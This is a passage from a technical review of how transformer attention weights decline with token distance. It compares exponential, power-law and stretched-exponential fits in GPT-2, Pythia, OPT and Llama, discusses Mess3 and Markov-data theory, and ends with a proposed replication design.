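| Same number, in a uniform window | 12,858.5 |

Comparing the first two rows tests the compression method. Perplexity rose by 96%, equivalent to 0.67 nats of loss per token, while the plan allowed a rise of at most 2%. Extending the cut-off to five decay lengths still left perplexity about 15% too high, although an exponential has less than 1% of its weight beyond that distance.

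The model did as well as with full attention when it kept the same number of weights but chose the largest ones for each query, so the number of weights wasn't the problem. Many of the weights it needs must therefore lie beyond the cut-off, at distances that vary with the text. This is a demanding comparison, though, because no other choice of the same number of weights keeps a larger share of the attention. The model also has to compute every score before it can choose. The result doesn't support any particular curve in distance.

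The exponential cut-off beat the uniform window by 8,989 standard deviations, so one registered prediction passed. As Lu acknowledges, this shows only how badly the window works. The window broke the model, so beating it can't show that the exponential is right.

The 96% is difficult to interpret because the decay lengths came from profiles that included padding, and the exponential fitted those profiles poorly. The median decay length at layer 12 was 85.6 tokens, which is inside the registered range, but most of the data behind it were padding. A cut-off based on the corrected profiles could do better or worse.

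The other is the attention sink. The cut-off drops the first token once the query is more than three decay lengths away. If GPT-2-medium attends to that token as heavily as GPT-2 small does, some of the rise in perplexity may come from losing the sink rather than distant words.

### Which conclusions survive

The exponential fails with or without the correction, winning almost no heads either way. But the count of two heads out of 384 exaggerates how poorly it fits. With 128 distances, the stretched exponential wins whenever its extra parameter reduces the squared error by more than about 1.6%. A head with *b* = 0.9 would probably count against the exponential, although most people would call its profile nearly exponential. The exponential could have won 65–85% of heads only if that many matched it almost exactly. The R² of 0.629 at the median layer is better evidence against it than the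 number of wins.

The results contradict the claim that most heads follow a power law, both at the median layer and over the whole model. The stretched exponential that replaces it is provisional, because it was the best of only three candidates, tested on very little text, and Lu points out that it may stand in for a mixture of ordinary exponentials. None of the three curves levels off, so the test also didn't cover the exponential with a plateau that Dangal and Shakya describe. Without the correlation, the comparison with glasses rests only on the shape of the curve.

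With the decay lengths that Lu used, discarding distant tokens roughly doubles GPT-2-medium's perplexity. This is evidence against that way of saving memory, whatever the true curve is, but it adds little to the case against exponential decay.

Collecting better data would take little computing time, since the whole experiment, including a second small model, ran in less than eight minutes on one desktop machine. A repeat could use several hundred documents with at least 512 real tokens each and treat the first token separately. It could also publish every head's fitted *b* with an interval from resampled documents, which would show how many heads are close to exponential as well as how often the exponential fit best.

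## Repeating the test across models, data and tasks

The exponential was the best-fitting curve for almost no attention heads in GPT-2-medium. Even a clean rerun of that test would cover only one trained model and one kind of text. To find out how far a result extends, a researcher has to repeat the test with a different model, dataset or task, and what counts as agreement depends on which of these changed.

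### The same curve again, or the same theory

For a one-head model trained on Mess3 with *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the derived decay factor is 0.55. Here is what the theory predicts when the experimenter changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Predicted decay factor |
|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 0.55 |
| A wider model, still with one layer and one head | 0.55 |
| A context of 40 tokens instead of 10 | 0.55 |
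| α = 0.4 instead of 0.6 | 0.55 |
| RoPE instead of learned position vectors | 0.55, as far as RoPE can produce it |
| *x* = 0.25 instead of 0.15 | 0.25 |

In the last row, finding 0.55 again would count against the theory, even though a test that checked only for exponential decay would still pass. Finding 0.25 would support the theory more strongly than any number of repetitions at *x* = 0.15.

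Changing the position encoding can also prevent the model from producing the predicted curve. ALiBi's usual formula gives a single head a slope of 1/256, or a decay factor of 0.996. An ALiBi model has no position vectors, so in its first layer only the penalty depends on distance, and the factor stays near 0.996 whatever the value of *x*. A failure there would not be evidence about the training data. A fair repetition would set the slope to 0.598 or let the model learn it.

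Nobody has derived a decay rate for pretrained language models, so repeating the test can only show whether the same description holds again. This makes it even more important to keep the method fixed: the candidate curves, the range of distances, the averaging, the treatment of padding and attention sinks, and the rule for choosing between the curves. In the two-head example, extending the range from 32 to 64 tokens changed which curve fitted the raw weights better.

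Distances in tokens are hard to compare across models because tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. If one model's tokens are 20% longer than another's and attention declines identically over the same text, the first model's decay length in tokens is about 17% shorter. A power law's exponent would not change, so exponents are easier to compare across model families than decay lengths.

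Dangal and Shakya used ten seeds for each of their main attention profiles, but those seeds selected texts and query positions for a model that was already trained. At a distance of 5 tokens, GPT-2's mean attention weight varied by only about 1% between seeds, so the average is precise for this GPT-2. This result doesn't show how much the average would differ in a second GPT-2 trained from other starting weights, and for most large models only one training run exists.

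### Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters

Lu describes two follow-ups to the GPT-2-medium test, each with its own registered prediction. The first used Pythia, a family of language models that share a design and training text but differ in size. If small size kept models from behaving like insulators, the share of heads best fitted by an exponential should have grown with model size.

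The share never rose above 0.08. It was 0.077 in the model with 14 million parameters, 0.006 at 1.4 billion and 0.029 at 12 billion. A U-shaped curve with its lowest point near 1.35 billion parameters fitted the shares better than the steady trend Lu had registered, by about 9 AIC points. Lu treats the U shape as a hypothesis because it emerged only after the data were collected. The result of the registered test was "ambiguous".

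Part of the U shape may come from dividing by different total numbers of heads. The smallest Pythia has 24 heads and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 384, but each has about two exponential heads. The 12-billion-parameter model has about 42 exponential heads out of 1,440.

Attention in some of these heads may not decay gradually. A head that attends almost entirely to the previous token has a profile close to 1 at distance 1 and close to 0 everywhere else. An exponential with a decay length of 0.2 tokens fits that profile very well, because it falls by over 99% with each additional token of distance. Comparing AIC values also yields a best-ranked curve for heads whose attention doesn't fall with distance. In 7 of the 144 heads of Pythia-160M, the fitted exponential was flat or rising.

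A low share at every size is still good evidence against the claim that most heads decay exponentially, at least within this family. As with GPT-2-medium, it is much weaker evidence about whether the heads are *nearly* exponential.

The second follow-up tested whether results transfer between model families. Lu compared the share of power-law heads minus the share of stretched-exponential heads across Pythia, OPT (a family from Meta) and GPT-2 models of similar size. An effect of model size within one family held up when Lu changed the text, but it had the opposite sign in another family at the same parameter count, so the registered claim failed. Lu concludes that asking whether attention becomes more exponential with scale makes sense only within a fixed family.

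This measure is fragile. In GPT-2-medium, removing padding turned a lead of 43 percentage points for power-law heads into a deficit of 30. A reversal between model families is informative only if each family was tested with the same texts, text lengths and masking. A follow-up that reuses the original code can also inherit its mistakes. Lu similarly notes that replications within one pipeline are not independent.

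### Why GPT-2 and OPT are not independent checks

GPT-2 and OPT both use learned position vectors, while Pythia uses RoPE. Lu had given this difference from Pythia as one reason to treat GPT-2 as an independent family. If GPT-2 and OPT both differ from Pythia in the same direction, position encoding could explain both differences, and the two families would provide only one comparison between encodings. They also split text into nearly the same tokens, since OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

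With only these three families, the effect of the encoding also can't be separated from the effects of Pythia's other differences, such as its training text. After the registered claim failed, Lu noticed that the results seemed to group better by position encoding than by size, but explicitly does not claim this as a finding. Lu adds that Dangal and Shakya had independently reached the same interpretation.

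Their attention profiles don't really support it. The table shows how much attention remains at two distances, relative to the weight at 5 tokens.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Left at 10 tokens | Left at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned | 12 | 48% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RoPE | 16 | 55% | 10% |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 62% | 18% |

The two models with learned positions have the fastest and slowest declines, and the RoPE model is between them. Dangal and Shakya attribute the rate of decline to depth, and the three models' rates do follow the order of their depths. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. A deeper RoPE model would be a better test. They examined one, the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, and report that it follows the same general pattern, but they don't give its profile.

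They do emphasise position encoding when discussing how models use function words. They replaced all the prepositions in a stretch of text before a target word with newlines, then compared the damage with the effect of replacing the same number of random content words. Replacing the prepositions did more damage at 16 of 21 distances in OPT, but at none in the smaller Llama. GPT-2 has the same kind of encoding as OPT, yet its prepositions mattered more at only 7 of 20 distances. Average effects also differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs. Encoding may contribute to these differences between models, but it can't fully explain them, and the experiment doesn't concern the shape of the decline.

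### An exponential with a plateau, or a power law

Dangal and Shakya describe the decline in all these models as exponential until about 40 or 50 tokens and flat after that, but they did not fit this or any other curve. Zhang argues for a power law. Fitting four curves to Dangal and Shakya's published averages for distances from 5 to 95 tokens gives the following typical errors, as a percentage of the measured weight.

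| Curve | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Power law | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Exponential with plateau | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Power law with plateau | 6% | 8% | 6% |

(These fits minimise proportional errors.)

The plain exponential fits poorly in every case. Adding a plateau, which takes one more parameter, makes it fit slightly better than a plain power law. When the power law also has a plateau, it fits GPT-2 clearly better than the exponential with a plateau does, Llama slightly better and OPT about equally well. The plain power law therefore fits worse because it lacks a plateau term, and this is not evidence for exponential decay.

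The range of distances matters more. Up to 50 tokens, a plain power law has a typical error of 3% for GPT-2, 4% for Llama and 3% for OPT, with exponents of 0.99, 0.85 and 0.67. The exponential with a plateau has errors of 9%, 7% and 6% over the same distances, despite its extra parameter. So the averages in the steep part of the decline, which Dangal and Shakya call exponential, are much closer to a power law.

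The evidence for a plateau comes mainly from distances of 65, 80 and 95 tokens, but in all three models the average weight is 6% to 23% higher at 95 than at 80, which a curve that levels off can't produce. At exactly 100 tokens, GPT-2's average jumps to about nine times its value at 95, because the first token of the text, an attention sink, comes into range. Dangal and Shakya exclude that distance. But if the tokens just after the first one also receive extra attention, they would raise the averages shortly before 100 and make the tail look flatter than it is. Leaving out the first ten or so positions as keys would show whether they do.

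The jump at distance 100 also suggests where the queries were. If the queries for each distance had started as early in the text as possible, the sink would have shown up at every distance. It appears only at 100, so the queries were apparently all at position 100 or later. In that case, the same kind of query supplied the data for every distance, and the growing number of available positions can't explain much of the decline. Dangal and Shakya concede that part of the shape may be an artefact of the softmax, but on this reading they may be conceding more than they need to.

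Averaging is still a serious problem because the profile pools all layers and heads, and layers differ greatly. In OPT, the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely it spreads, falls from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 50 tokens to one over about 2. Exponential heads with a wide range of decay lengths can average to a power law with an exponent near 1, so GPT-2's exponent of 0.99 could occur even if every head were exponential. Lu's head-by-head fits suggest that they aren't, which the pooled profile could not have shown.

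Zhang's power law, by contrast, is part of the design of a three-layer translation model. Zhang argues that people use short constructions more often than long ones, so related words are usually close together, and expects the frequency of longer constructions to fall as a power of their length. The only regression offered in support is on the model's accuracy over ten rounds of training, and the argument uses no measured attention profiles.

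The translation results don't show an advantage for the power law either. Validation accuracy was 70.45% with the power-law factor and 70.48% with a trainable version of ALiBi's linear penalty. When Zhang also scaled the value vectors by the distance factor and made ALiBi's factor multiply the scores, the figures were 70.73% and 70.76%. Without repeated training runs, differences of 0.03 points are too small to show which curve works better.

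The two reports barely contradict each other, because one describes averages from pretrained language models by eye and the other proposes a curve for a translation model. A power law that flattens beyond 50 tokens is the best short description of the published averages, and even that may be a property of the mixture being averaged.

### Does the average decline affect what models can do?

Dangal and Shakya consider the average decline largely descriptive, mainly because of the bias towards function words and punctuation. In OPT, the effects of this bias roughly cancelled out. It reduced the loss of prediction quality with distance by 1.6 percentage points on average between 10 and 30 tokens, and increased that loss by 0.3 points between 40 and 90. In Llama 3.2 3B, the bias did harm, by up to 5 points, though that result comes from two runs.

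By contrast, inserting commas at clause boundaries did help. At 80 tokens, GPT-2's probability for the target word fell by 0.007 when the researchers inserted commas and by 0.029 when they inserted random words. A new comma gets its own vectors in every layer, and later tokens can use the information in those vectors. The researchers take this as evidence that function words contribute through what the model computes at their positions more than through the amount of attention they receive. However, the random words went into random places, so position may explain some of the difference.

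They also tested retrieval, using prompts that each contained four facts with invented names, separated by filler. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, so guessing would give 25%. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, the smaller Llama in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. OPT's attention declines more slowly than Llama's, so the attention curves correctly predict that OPT will retrieve better at long distances, although the paper says they predict the opposite.

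Both models improved as the target moved further away, OPT from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, which counts against a simple link between the decline and retrieval. But moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The comparison therefore neither establishes nor rules out a connection.

### A source where single tokens carry no clue

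In Mess3, each token on its own is evidence about the state. A harder case is the process that emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. An observer needs combinations of tokens to work out which bits are random and what the next determined bit will be.

The process has five hidden states: one before the first bit, two that record whether the first bit was 0 or 1, and two in which the next token has to be 1 or has to be 0. In that order, the starting belief is

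$$\pi = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac16, \tfrac16, \tfrac16, \tfrac16\right)$$

After a single token 0, Bayes' rule gives (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6). The correction is therefore

$$b_0 - \pi = \left(0, \tfrac16, -\tfrac16, 0, 0\right)$$

A token 0 raises the probability of the state "the first bit was 0" and lowers that of "the first bit was 1" by the same amount. One step later, each of these states leads with equal probability to the state that must emit 1 and the state that must emit 0, so the two changes cancel and multiplying the correction by *T* gives exactly zero. The same happens for a token 1.

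If each earlier token's contribution is zero, the sum of separate corrections is also zero, so attention would contribute nothing. The formula that gives a decay factor of 0.55 for Mess3 gives 0 here, yet a model can't predict every third bit without using earlier bits. The eigenvalues alone would have been misleading, because three of them, the cube roots of 1, have size 1. They have that size because the process never loses its three-step cycle, but no single token provides any information about that cycle.

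In preliminary results, a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer learned the process fairly well, with a loss about 12% above the lowest possible. Some of its attention fell with distance, but in the last layer, whereas the Mess3 theory puts the decay in the first. No known parameter of the process sets the decay rate, which may differ between heads. The value output vectors clustered by token but were much less parallel than in the Mess3 models. Because the decaying curve appears where the theory predicts none, it does not count as a replication. It suggests that the theory needs terms for combinations of tokens.

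### Markov data and fixed offsets

In a Markov process of order *k*, the next symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols, with no hidden state. Attention should then fall on particular offsets and on nothing further back.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, generated each Markov process at random, so a model had to infer the rules from the sequence itself. For order 1, a good strategy is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and see what followed them. This requires each position to have information about the symbol before it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous symbol. The pattern was nearly the same for all 100 test sequences, so it depended on position and hardly on content. For higher orders, the attention patterns depended more on the symbols.

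Rajaraman and colleagues found that a model can learn order *k* with fewer than *k* heads, so it doesn't need a separate head for each offset. Models with one head per layer learned order 4 with two layers and order 8 with three. They also constructed a three-layer solution by hand. Its single first-layer head has weights proportional to 2, 4, 8 and so on at distances 1 to *k*, and zero beyond. For *k* = 4, the weights are 0.07, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.53, so they grow with distance. Powers of two give each possible sequence of symbols a different sum, just as binary digits identify a number.

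Reversing the order of the weights would distinguish sequences equally well, and the weights would then decline exponentially by a factor of 0.5 per token over *k* tokens. A head with that profile would have nothing to do with forgetting, so an exponential can serve a purpose unrelated to the one in the Mess3 derivation. There is no evidence that trained models use this code. Its factor would stay at 0.5 when the process changes, and its window would end at *k*.

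Mess3 becomes a Markov process of order 1 when α reaches 1, because each token then reveals the state with certainty. Earlier tokens become useless, but the derived decay factor stays at 1 − 3*x*. In contrast, the factor for the weighting that minimises the squared error falls, at *x* = 0.15, to 0.18 for α = 0.9 and to 0 for α = 1. Training models on Mess3 data with α close to 1 would therefore test the two accounts where their predictions differ most.

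### Comparing an output map with a theoretical one

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. They tested a different theory of what it had learned, in which attention collects the last few tokens and the output map applies the best linear prediction rule to them. The output map is the matrix that turns internal vectors into scores for the next token.

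They first calculated the best rule for a window of eight tokens. Then they fitted a linear probe that recovers the window's contents from the model's vectors after attention. Combining the rule with the probe gave a predicted output map that differed very little from the learned one. Predictions made from the vectors before attention were poor, as expected if attention collects the window's contents. The mismatch shrank as the window lengthened to about six tokens, then stayed level.

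This test is theory-based because the best rule comes from the data source. But the probe comes from the trained model and has 24 outputs fitted to 64-dimensional vectors, so agreement is easier to get than it would be with a fixed slope of ln(1 − 3*x*). Dai and colleagues also show that attention is concentrated on a few recent tokens, but they don't fit a curve to it.

They describe their source by how random its transitions and tokens are. By a rough calculation, a Mess3 process with the same randomness would have *x* of about 0.03 and α of about 0.70. The derived factor would then be 0.91, leaving 57% of the weight after six tokens, while the least-squares factor would be 0.74, leaving 16%. In their result, tokens stop mattering beyond a window of about six, which seems closer to the 16% figure. But the source may not be symmetric like Mess3, and the window comes from a comparison of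 output maps, so this is only a reason to measure the slope in such a model.

Dai and colleagues then gave pretrained models long sequences from hidden Markov models as prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe could read the correct belief about the hidden state from several layers. To test whether the model used this belief to make predictions, they ran it on one sequence and replaced its internal vector with the one from another sequence. When the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, the belief was already readable in the first three layers, but replacing even the whole vector changed the prediction to the one implied by the other sequence only in later layers. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but the replacement failed altogether.

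A second model's internals can thus match a theory as the first model's did, even if the second model doesn't depend on that match. A replication across models therefore has to repeat the substitution test as well as the measurement.

### Tasks that change what distance means

For next-token prediction on Mess3, it is natural to measure distance from the current token back to an earlier one, but in a task that involves recalling a sequence, the distance that matters may start from a different position.

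Ji-An and colleagues compared attention heads in 2024 with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a psychological theory of how people recall lists of words. In that theory, memory carries a context that drifts as new items arrive. Each step multiplies the old context by a factor ρ and adds the new item, so an item from *d* steps ago contributes in proportion to

$$\rho^{d}$$

This is an exponential. Recalling an item brings back part of its old context, which makes its neighbours in the list easier to recall, especially the next one.

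Some attention heads behave similarly when a sequence occurs twice. When a token appears for the second time, they attend to the region around its first occurrence, and most strongly to the token that came next. The test compares this pattern with the memory theory's prediction, both as a function of distance from the first occurrence. An ordinary attention profile, which measures distance from the current token, would not show the pattern clearly. If the repetition comes 50 tokens later, the peak is 49 tokens back, so when the gap varies between texts, averaging spreads the peak over many distances.

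The researchers fitted the memory theory's parameters to the heads, so a close match shows that the curves have a similar shape, not that the rate was predicted in advance. Predicting it, as was done for Mess3, would require deriving ρ from the statistics of the training text. The comparison still shows that anyone repeating the test on a new task must state where distance is counted from before measuring a curve.

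### A compact replication design

The small models come first, because they are cheap and the theory specifies their rates.

1. **Seeds and settings.** Train one-layer, one-head models on Mess3 with *x* = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, each with α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and five random starts per combination, 45 models in all. Fit one shared decay factor per model to the columns of the attention matrix. The prediction is that the mean factor for each combination lies within 0.02 of 1 − 3*x*, whatever the value of α.
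2. **Architecture.** At *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, change one thing at a time: double the width, lengthen the context to 40 tokens, switch to RoPE, or switch to ALiBi with a trainable slope. Use five random starts each and the same tolerance.
3. **Other sources.** Write down the predicted curve for Mess3 with α = 1, for a source with two decay rates, and for the process with every third bit determined. Two of these are already in doubt, and a theory that survives them would be considerably stronger.
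4. **Pretrained models.** Choose models of about a billion parameters that differ in position encoding, such as Pythia, OPT, Llama and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. Give them all the same 500 documents with at least 512 real tokens in every tokenizer. Use queries from position 300 onwards and distances from 1 to 256, and report attention sinks separately. Fit each head with an exponential, a power law and a stretched exponential, each with and without a plateau, and judge them on held-out documents. Repeat with computer code and with shuffled tokens.
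5. **Position encoding by itself.** Train small language models that are identical except for the encoding, with at least three random starts each. Published families can't substitute for this step, because they differ in too many other ways.
6. **Dependence.** In a sample of heads from each model, overwrite the attention weights with the predicted or best-fitting curve, and with the head's own average profile for comparison.

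Each trained model counts as one case, so running a thousand more documents through it makes its profile more precise but doesn't add a second case. Model families that share a position encoding count as one check on the effect of encoding. In steps 4 to 6, no theory predicts a rate for natural text, so the result to report for each model is the spread of fitted curves across its heads, along with its loss after substitution.
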